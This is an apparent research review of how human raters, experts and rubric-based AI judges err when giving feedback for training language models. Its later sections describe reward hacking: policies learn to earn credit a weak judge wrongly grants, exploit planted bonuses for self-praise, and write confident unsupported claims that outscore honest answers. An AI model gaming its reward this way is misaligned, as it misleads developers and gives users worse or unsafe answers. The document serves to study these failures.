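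This is very different from the academic studies. A retail specialist in the investigation described a limit of three and a half hours on one task, which is 70 times the three minutes that Hosking's crowdworkers had for a pair of outputs. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because most of those hours go into writing the test, which someone or something else then applies to the outputs. Katya's second project was much more like the studies. She judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English, on criteria such as whether the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Her marketing experience would have been some help with that, but she was hardly an expert in it.

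The additional review should catch careless work and obvious mistakes, but it may miss a mistake that the first worker made for lack of information, unless the reviewer has that information.

### Time pressure, training and chatbots

Almost everyone interviewed for the investigation said that requirements grew as a project went on, while the time allowed and the pay went down. The retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, and then to three and a half. Katya's third project was nearly the same as her first, except that her requests also had to make the model fail. She had the same amount of time and was paid $8 an hour less. Mercor uses software to record what contractors do on their computers, and managers threatened to remove people who were too slow.

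Some of them responded by working for free. Chris, who used to write for television, switched the tracker off while he read the instructions and whenever he went over the limit. The recorded times are therefore too short, and a manager who looks at them may conclude that the limit was generous and perhaps lower it again.

Workers outside the expert projects report similar problems. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. Their median pay was $15 an hour, close to what Hosking's crowdworkers earned, so part of the industry's workforce may be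 similar to the one in the academic studies.

This evidence may be skewed, because a union has an interest in documenting bad conditions and people with grievances may be more willing to give an interview. The 160 workers also did many kinds of data work, not only chatbot rating. Most importantly, none of these accounts compares the workers' ratings with correct answers. Someone who feels rushed after three and a half hours may still do far better than someone who has three minutes. Still, the accounts are evidence against assuming that labs have solved the problem of time simply by hiring specialists and paying them by the hour.

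Time pressure also gives workers a reason to use chatbots. The retail specialist admitted to asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a request so that they would fail to answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, had it rewritten to sound more human. All the data companies forbid this, and their employees described filtering out AI-written material as a constant battle.

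Her case shows a contractor using chatbots to write a task. It isn't evidence that contractors use them to rate outputs, and how common that is is unknown. It would not be surprising, because the motive is the same and a rating is harder to trace. A reviewer may notice that a paragraph reads like ChatGPT, but can't tell from a score of 4 out of 5 whether a person or a chatbot chose it. If contractors often rate this way, labs are paying for human judgment and getting AI feedback. The labs' checks might even look better, since raters who copy a chatbot will tend to agree with an AI judge.

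### Which change should remove which error?

The academic studies and the 2022 papers suggest several causes of crowdworker error, and the labs' pipeline changes address some of them more directly than others. Two further studies help identify the causes.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, with 468 Prolific workers who assessed 900 responses from AI assistants. The judge's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while individual workers' agreement with the average of the other workers was 0.32. The researchers inspected cases where the judge and the workers disagreed, and tended to side with the judge. They suggested that the workers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time. This explanation is a guess, and the researchers were not neutral because they had set up the judge themselves.

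*Safe RLHF* (2023) provides better evidence about instructions. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference, they agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%, and the crowdworkers also agreed more often with the researchers. Clearer questions improved agreement without any change in expertise, although raters still disagreed about a third of the time.

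The table gives the change that should remove each cause if it works as intended, and what might survive it.

| Likely cause of error | Where it appears | Change that should remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Hosking and colleagues | Longer tasks, paid by the hour | Time limits that shrink during a project |
| No looking things up | Sharma and colleagues forbade it; Anthropic didn't expect it in 2022 | Search tools and AI-assisted review | Questions that a search can't settle; over-reliance on the AI assistant |
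| Missing knowledge | Suspected in *HumanAgencyBench* | Expert contractors | Questions outside the expert's field |
| Vague instructions | *Safe RLHF*; Anthropic's raters in 2022 | Rubrics and separate questions | Qualities that nobody wrote into the rubric |
| Liking for agreement | Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's preference data | Rubrics that reward correcting the user; AI judges | Beliefs and tastes that the rater, the rubric's writer or the judge shares with the user |
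| Facts the rater cannot observe | InstructGPT's raters, who had to guess at users' intentions | None of the changes above | Most of the original error |

Researchers can test predictions based on the first three rows. If time and search matter most, the same crowdworkers should do much better once they have both. If knowledge matters most, physicians should outperform crowdworkers on medical answers but not on legal ones.

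Raters' preference for agreement is harder to address. Labs can write instructions against the forms they already know about. For the final InstructGPT evaluation, OpenAI told raters that a good answer should refute any false assumption in the question, and gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Such an instruction works only if the rater knows that the assumption is false. It also doesn't affect feedback from ordinary users, who rate answers to their own questions and may well believe the assumption.

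Unlike the others, the last cause doesn't depend much on who the rater is. Early in the InstructGPT project, OpenAI asked its contractors whether each output was potentially harmful. It later dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The contractors also hadn't written most of the prompts, and OpenAI acknowledged that they might misjudge what a user wanted. Contractors in the expert data trade may know even less, since they often don't know which company they are working for or what the project is for.

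Labs can make some of these facts observable. In Anthropic's election example, a rater could check the number of electoral votes in a few seconds, but the text alone doesn't show whether the model searched Google. A log of the model's actions would show that, and an automatic test can show whether code runs. But a log can't show whether a patient left out an important symptom, or whether a business plan will fail two years later. A specialist may guess better than a crowdworker about such things, but both must judge mainly by what the answer says and how convincing it sounds. The crowdworker findings are more likely to transfer to these errors than to any others in the table.

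## Do expert raters make fewer systematic errors?

The most direct way to find out whether better-qualified raters help is to have experts and crowdworkers judge the same items, but few public datasets allow this. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset that does, with 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison and could call a tie.

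Raters in the same group often disagreed, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed and the two crowdworkers agreed. In 9.2% of these, the experts chose one answer and the crowdworkers chose the other. In another 14.4%, one pair called a tie and the other picked a winner. Jha considers 9.2% a lower bound, because raters probably agree within their group more often when a comparison is easy.

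Jha found a similar rate on MT-Bench, a smaller dataset of human judgments about six other models. The benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 cases. No crowdworkers took part.

### Expertise or noise?

Nobody checked which pair was right, and the reversals may have little to do with expertise, so 9.2% is not necessarily the share of crowdworker labels that an expert would correct.

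The two experts on a MultiPref comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. When raters are this inconsistent, two pairs will sometimes reverse each other by chance. Suppose that all four raters come from the same population, that ties are impossible, and that each rater has a probability $q$ of choosing the more popular answer. Among comparisons in which both pairs are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

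$$\frac{2q^2(1-q)^2}{\left(q^2+(1-q)^2\right)^2}$$

With $q = 0.82$ this comes to about 9%, so Jha's figure is roughly what one would expect if experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable and fairly noisy. The reversal rate alone therefore can't establish that the groups differ. The calculation doesn't show that they are the same either, because real comparisons vary in difficulty and allow ties. Jha's finding that three AI judges agreed slightly more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts is weak evidence of a real difference. Comparing single raters would be more informative. If expertise matters, an expert and a crowdworker should disagree more often than two experts do.

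MultiPref's experts may also be less expert than the word suggests. They had passed a screening, according to Jha, but the dataset's creators class them as expert crowdworkers, and that label may not mean much. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who had declared expertise in English got 68.5% right, those who hadn't got 69.0%, and local students with training in the subject got 80.8%. MT-Bench's 58 "expert-level" raters were mostly graduate students, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Comparisons between such groups provide little evidence about how a cardiologist would rate answers about cardiology.

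### Why single comparisons matter when the averages agree

Jha also ranked the six models in each dataset twice, once from each group's labels, and got the same order both times. This offers only limited reassurance, because six models are few and some of them were far apart. Jha calculates that with ten models, changing the group of raters would have an 86% chance of altering the ranking in at least one place.

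Even if switching from crowdworkers to experts left the ranking of models unchanged, it could still change what a reward model learns, because a ranking depends on averages and a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Suppose models X and Y meet 1,000 times, and in 100 of these a confident wrong answer competes with a cautious right one. Each model gives the confident answer in 50 of those cases. Crowdworkers always choose the confident answer, and experts always choose the cautious one. When experts replace crowdworkers, each model loses 50 wins and gains 50 others, so the ranking stays the same. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels learns to reward confidence in these cases, while one trained on the experts' labels learns to penalise it.

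The example works because the reversals follow a pattern. Random differences between the groups would mostly average out in training, as they do in a ranking. Jha did not train a reward model and presents the effect on training as a conjecture. The analysis did find that the groups disagreed about equally often whether the competing models were close in quality or far apart. Sorting the 265 reversals by tone, length and correctness would show whether they contain anything that a policy could learn to exploit, but nobody seems to have done this.

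*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) similarly examines disagreement among raters in general, using comparisons on which MultiPref's raters split. The most common reason was how long the answer should be (38%), followed by formatting, ambiguous prompts and the wording of refusals (20% each). Errors in an answer played a role in only 14%. This suggests that much of the disagreement is about taste, which more expertise wouldn't remove. Factual mistakes could still be common in the labels, since an error that all four raters miss causes no disagreement.

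Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores can fail to show how divided the raters were. They trained a reward model on the majority labels of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters score each of two answers from 1 to 5. Where the raters agreed, the model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. Where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. Training a policy on those scores would reward it almost as much for following a narrow majority as for following a consensus.

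### Where the groups clearly differ

The clearest evidence that expertise matters comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, a 2025 study of how people judge emotional support. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another replies. Crowdworkers and three communication experts rated the replies on 21 measures, such as whether the reply validated the person's emotions.

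The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the second figure, but its results for the separate measures support 0.33.) Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than experts on 18 of the 21 measures. Among conversations that the experts considered dismissive, 48% had at least one crowdworker who thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, a kind of disagreement that never occurred between two experts.

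Crowdworkers agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, even on one set of conversations where the crowdworkers had received an hour of training and another that had a median of three crowdworkers per conversation. The difference is therefore systematic, and it matters for model training because a policy rewarded according to crowdworkers' ratings would be penalized less for being dismissive.

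But the crowdworkers may not have been the ones in error. On six of the measures, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and their ratings agreed better with the crowdworkers' (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). The experts were further off if the aim is for users to feel understood, but users' feelings aren't decisive if the aim is to follow professional principles about what helps people. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the users' and the crowdworkers' scores, which would make the two groups look more alike than their judgments were.

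A second comparison, in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), covers news summaries that both crowdworkers and experts rated for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Agreement between the two groups on consistency was −0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The crowdworkers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' most common score varied. This fits Hosking and colleagues' suspicion that crowdworkers form an overall impression and apply it to every criterion. The results don't show that crowdworkers overlooked false statements, though, because the summaries seldom contradicted their sources and the experts mostly gave them high marks for consistency.

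On some tasks, crowdworkers do nearly as well as an expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026), crowdworkers labeled German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. They judged first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, rather than answering one broad question. An expert who hadn't seen the labels agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88.3% of 120 comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers were unanimous.

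The raters labeled short comments rather than choosing between model outputs, and the researchers kept six of the eight recruits after a qualification test. An earlier pilot with a single broad question had produced very low agreement. This result suggests that vague questions cause some of what looks like a lack of expertise, so a lab that hires experts and rewrites its instructions at the same time can't tell from better ratings alone which change was responsible.

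### When experts disagree

If experts shared an accurate standard, they should at least agree with one another. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested this with three certified psychiatrists, who rated 360 model responses to messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm. They had a detailed description of each score and had spent 90 minutes beforehand practising on examples and discussing their differences.

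The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The first term is the variance due to the responses, the second is the variance due to some raters being consistently stricter than others, and the third is the remaining variance. An ICC of 1 would mean that a score depends only on the response, and by convention a value below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087, for whether the response was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC across all factors from 0.269 to 0.525, which still rates only as fair.

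Disagreement also varied by topic. Jafari and colleagues measured it as an average deviation in points on the five-point scale. The deviation was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The researchers emphasise that disagreement was greatest where safety matters most, although responses that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher deviation than those that might support suicidal thoughts, at 0.602. The differences between topics were modest, at most about a seventh of a point.

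The low ICC values somewhat exaggerate the problem for training. A rater who is stricter about everything lowers the ICC without changing which answer wins a comparison. On the factor with the lowest reliability, one psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Those scores mostly differ from Rater A's by a fixed amount, and they contain little information about which response is better. A fixed gap would do more harm if a lab assigned each answer to only one rater, because an answer's score would then depend on which rater scored it.

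The ICC also falls when the responses are all very similar. This may have happened with the harm ratings, but it is hard to tell because the paper describes the scale in two incompatible ways. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every factor, but in the results, a higher harm score means more harm. Rater C's average severity score of 4.73 could therefore mean that the responses were nearly harmless or nearly all dangerous.

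### Error or professional philosophy?

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that their disagreements came from different principles. Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Rater B asked whether the response would encourage the person to seek help, and Rater C put the most weight on cultural context. When scoring how a response handled the limits of AI, Rater C gave a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

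It seems wrong to call either position an error. A developer could end this disagreement by adding one sentence to the instructions on whether the reminder is required. Jafari and colleagues object that this would make one of the experts abandon a defensible clinical view. That is true, but the model will either include the reminder or leave it out, so somebody has to decide. Under Coyne's distinction, the psychiatrists would then be standing in for the developer, and departing from the ruling would count as an error.

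Experts' judgments about harm can be wrong, because whether a response makes a suicidal person safer is partly a matter of fact. If two psychiatrists make incompatible predictions, at least one is wrong. But neither can see who the user is or what happens afterwards, and checking the quality of the text won't reveal which prediction was mistaken.

A lab's choice of experts therefore influences the direction of the errors. A panel of raters mostly like Rater A would reward different behaviour from a panel of raters like Rater C, and the raters within each panel would agree well with each other. We don't know how common these outlooks are among psychiatrists. Because the study had only one rater per philosophy, it also can't separate a philosophy's effect from a rater's personal habits.

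### Agreement after an hour's work

The psychiatrists work in a field with unusually few clear answers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covers a much wider range, with tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast. Professionals from the relevant occupation compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. A comparison took over an hour on average, more than 20 times as long as Hosking's crowdworkers had for a pair of outputs.

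The professionals agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. A rater's verdict $H$ is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if a human professional's work is better, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is the average of $1 - |H_1 - H_2|$ over all pairs of raters, so if one rater picks a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half an agreement. Raters who flipped coins would score 50%, and raters who picked at random among the three verdicts would score 56%, so 70.8% is moderate agreement. It is close to the 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors in 2022, although the tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much for an exact comparison.

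Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. The models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and current models are considerably better. Experts therefore probably face more close comparisons now than in 2025, and Wu's experiments found that wrong labels do the most damage on those. GDPval is an evaluation, so its figures show what careful expert grading can achieve, not how accurate OpenAI's training data is. If OpenAI's training raters have less than an hour per comparison, they may well agree less often than GDPval's graders did.

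### When experts write the answers

Audits of expert-written test sets come closer than agreement rates to measuring how often experts are wrong about facts. The best-known of these test sets is Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test frontier models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and several AI models check the questions and official answers, and a second group of experts made the final decision.

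The auditors passed 668 questions (27%) without changes, approved 1,143 after revising them, and classed 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were sound. Some revisions fixed only the notation or the explanation, but in every subject, wrong answers were the most common defect in the answers that the auditors corrected. For example, one question was about a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often a draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The official answer was less than always, on the grounds that there are small numerical differences between chips' calculations, but in theory the draft is always accepted.

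The corrections greatly changed the models' scores. On questions whose wording or answer the auditors had revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. This gain may be partly an artifact, because the auditors used AI models to flag suspicious answers and propose repairs. If the experts deferred to those models too readily, some of the "corrections" would be answers that models tend to give, and scores would rise even where those answers were wrong.

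The error rate in Humanity's Last Exam is probably higher than in ordinary expert work. Its organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model is almost certain to fail a question whose official answer is wrong. The selection therefore favoured wrong answers as well as hard questions. But the expert data trade selects requests the same way when it pays for "stumpers", and training on a request with a mistaken ideal answer rewards the mistake. The audit covered an evaluation set, and nobody has published a comparable one for a lab's training data.

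### Do tone and length mislead experts?

The crowdworker studies found that raters overrated confident or long answers. The closest evidence for experts comes from MOOVE, a platform on which clinicians compare answers to medical questions and score each answer separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer.

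The researchers then tried to predict the clinicians' choices, using the 5,168 comparisons with complete data. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit). Elhassan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that surface features outweigh safety. That seems too strong, because completeness is hardly a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning can be dangerous. Clinicians may also prefer a longer answer because it contains more of what the patient needs.

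Their other results are more favourable to clinicians than the paper's title suggests. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of comparisons, and the one they had rated more harmful in 4.0%. In 39% of comparisons, they had rated the chosen answer no more accurate than the other, but nearly all of these were ties, in which clinicians had to choose on some other basis.

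Unfortunately, these percentages don't measure the most important error, a clinician believing a confident falsehood. The same clinician gave both the preference and the accuracy score, so one who believed a falsehood would rate it as accurate and also prefer it, and the two judgments would agree.

GDPval similarly hints that presentation can sway experts. The professionals preferred Claude Opus 4.1 overall, even though GPT-5 was more accurate. Claude's particular strength was the appearance of its documents and slides. However, good presentation is part of professional work, and Claude may have won many comparisons in which both results were correct.

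Experts also don't check everything. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed ten researchers testing a system that answers questions about scientific papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, which is much more than most crowdworkers do. But only one deliberately checked the citations, and the others noticed wrong ones only by accident. A policy trained on their ratings would be under more pressure to describe the papers correctly than to cite them correctly.

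No published study appears to vary the assertiveness or length of model outputs, or their agreement with the user, and measure how expert raters respond. Hosking and colleagues' design could be used for this with few changes. Specialists would plant errors in some medical answers and confirm them. Other physicians would then rate the answers in assertive and cautious versions with identical content. The raters would have a search engine and as much time as a lab gives its contractors.

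The gap between the two versions would matter more than the total number of missed errors. If physicians missed equally few errors in both, that would be good reason to think the assertiveness finding doesn't transfer to medical raters. If they missed far fewer errors than crowdworkers do, but most of the ones they missed were in the assertive version, they would still be rewarding answers for sounding sure.

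## Do detailed rubrics remove the bias?

A physician who writes a rubric doesn't see the answers that an AI judge later scores with it, so the physician's preference for confident or well-formatted text has little direct effect on the reward. A language model can also write the rubric. Either way, the quality of the reward depends on whether the judge applies the rubric correctly and the rubric covers everything important.

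### From a list of criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual calculation. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not. The judge gives a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion's description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

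$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for each desirable thing it does and each undesirable thing it avoids. Dividing the points by the total weight puts the reward between 0 and 1.

Suppose that a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The model replies: "Avoid ibuprofen, because it raises the risk of bleeding when you take it with warfarin. Paracetamol is usually safer, and you can take up to 8 grams a day." A short rubric might score this as follows:

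| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | No | 0 |
| States that the combination is safe | −4 | No | 4 |

The answer gets 12 of 14 points, a reward of 0.86. But 8 grams of paracetamol is twice the usual daily maximum and can cause serious liver damage. No criterion mentions the dose, so the answer loses no points for the mistake. The model could get the last two points by telling the patient to ask a pharmacist. A careless judge might award them just for a remark that doctors often recommend paracetamol.

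### The case for rubrics

The formula does not reward tone. A judge who has to decide whether the answer explains the risk of bleeding is also less able to rely on an overall impression, which Hosking and colleagues suspected crowdworkers of doing. A polished answer that omits the risk loses three points. Developers can also see which criterion produced a surprising score, whereas they learn very little from a bare preference for one answer over another.

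Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no sign that AI judges with a rubric favour longer answers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Sonnet's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but averaged almost the same share of full marks (0.875 against 0.868). Neither model clearly favoured its own answers.

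Lin also tested which part of the rubric mattered. Removing the detailed criteria and leaving only the official answer made no measurable difference to how well the judges agreed (an ICC of 0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answer too lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised the average score by 0.074. Agreement therefore depended mainly on the official answer, which is encouraging for exam questions, but labs often use rubrics because a prompt has no official answer. A judge that relies on an official answer will also apply a wrong one, and the audit of Humanity's Last Exam suggests this is a real risk. No person graded Lin's exams, and nobody trained a model to exploit the judges, so the experiment shows how rubrics work before a policy starts to optimise against them.

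Some evidence suggests that training on rubrics works better than training on overall ratings. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rubric training brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so part of the larger gain could come from learning to satisfy rubrics in general. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have definite answers.

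Rubrics also reduce AI judges' tendency to favour their own outputs, but they don't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that this tendency was much weaker when judges applied yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two answers. But it persisted even when a program could check every verdict. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time about whether code would pass particular tests, but when code failed, it was about 20 times as likely to overlook the failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. This should probably worry a lab that uses one of its own models to judge the next one.

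### Do physicians agree on the verdicts?

HealthBench is the best-known set of expert-written rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 different physician-written criteria. Some criteria cover medical accuracy, and others cover matters such as tone or whether the answer sends the patient to a doctor when necessary.

Turning a general judgment into yes-or-no questions did not make physicians agree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and in 22.5% of cases the verdicts conflicted. Since the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, two of them doing so at random would have conflicted about 35% of the time. So they agreed more than chance would predict, but not by an enormous margin.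 (The three psychiatrists described earlier also disagreed widely, despite having a detailed description of each score.)

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with agreement ranging from 55% to 75% in both cases. This is a reasonable argument for letting an AI judge apply the criteria, since another physician might not be more consistent. But it doesn't show that the judge and the physicians make the same mistakes, or that either is usually right when they disagree.

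Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while 81.8% was specific to the case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but they were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Better-specified prompts would therefore help somewhat, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

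### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics were mostly machine-generated. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

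Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the three on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of each.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which an answer had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share of that new credit, by weight, all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the stronger models' scores levelled off, so the policy was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge without satisfying the rubric. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

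These percentages are hard to interpret as error rates. A criterion can be newly credited because the answer improved or because the judge made a mistake, and when answers improve slowly, mistakes will make up much of the new credit even if the policy isn't exploiting them. A steady 15–21% might therefore be ordinary judge error. The rise under the weak judge, together with the widening gap in scores, is much better evidence that the policy had found something to exploit.

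A test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with physicians' criteria and GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed the same divergence. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its figures give 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

In 36% of the mistaken credits, the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it, and in 29%, the judge accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. So a better judge makes the problem smaller without changing its direction.

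Labs have much better judges than GPT-4o-mini, so the 65% should not be applied to them. But even a small weakness in a judge is dangerous if the policy can learn to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting weaknesses. It added a bonus of 0.5 to a rubric judge's score whenever the answer contained a particular feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a specific format. It tested each bonus on a medical task and an instruction-following task, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

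The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, which also made it worse at the tasks. Ordinary rubric training raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, and real judges may have no comparable weakness, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

Its more informative result is that the policy found a weakness sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. On the medical task, the policy began to exploit the blessing phrases at step 68, but it didn't begin to exploit self-praise, which mostly accompanied worse answers, until step 460. A confident tone probably accompanies correct answers more often than not, so if a lab's judge were at all biased toward confidence, a policy would presumably find that bias early.

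### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss the 8 grams of paracetamol, because the rubric doesn't mention the dose. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in the medical model trained with the strong judge. They had the three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

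The judges without the rubric also rated separate qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the ratings changed with training, for prompts like those used in training and for HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Training-type prompts | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
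| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain why only completeness clearly improved. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and under 9% was on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. It is much easier to list ten facts that belong in an answer than to list every false thing a model might say. Over training, answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the criteria for required content to 42.5%, but fell slightly on the criteria for avoiding undesirable content, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

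Answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Lin found that judges with a rubric don't favour length itself, but that, within a question, longer answers tended to score higher because they covered more of the criteria. If every extra paragraph might satisfy another criterion and almost nothing penalises padding, the policy will learn to write more. Training with a rubric can therefore favour long answers, as crowdworkers do, even when the judge has no preference for length.

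The evidence that the answers got worse is weaker than the two headline percentages make it seem. The judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions to rate factual correctness by counting false claims, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, and to place a long answer with several mistakes below an entirely accurate short one. These instructions penalize long answers almost by design. When answers to the same prompt met more of the "should contain" criteria, they tended to include more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not change. The model therefore seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

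That could still be bad for patients, who may act on a single false claim. But no physician compared the answers, and physicians might have disagreed with the AI judges. Clinicians on the MOOVE platform, after all, preferred longer answers.

### Confident answers that a rubric rewards

A rubric can overvalue definite answers as well as completeness. Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One prompt required a single, unhedged probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no chance of working. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while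 an honest explanation that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

This is the same problem as the confident falsehoods in the crowdworker studies, except that here the mistake is in the rubric. A model tried to exploit the rubrics on 150 such questions, and it succeeded if its answer made a claim that the evidence did not support but still scored at least as high as an honest answer. It succeeded on 8% of the questions when Claude Opus 5 had written the rubrics and on 26% when GPT-5.4-mini had.

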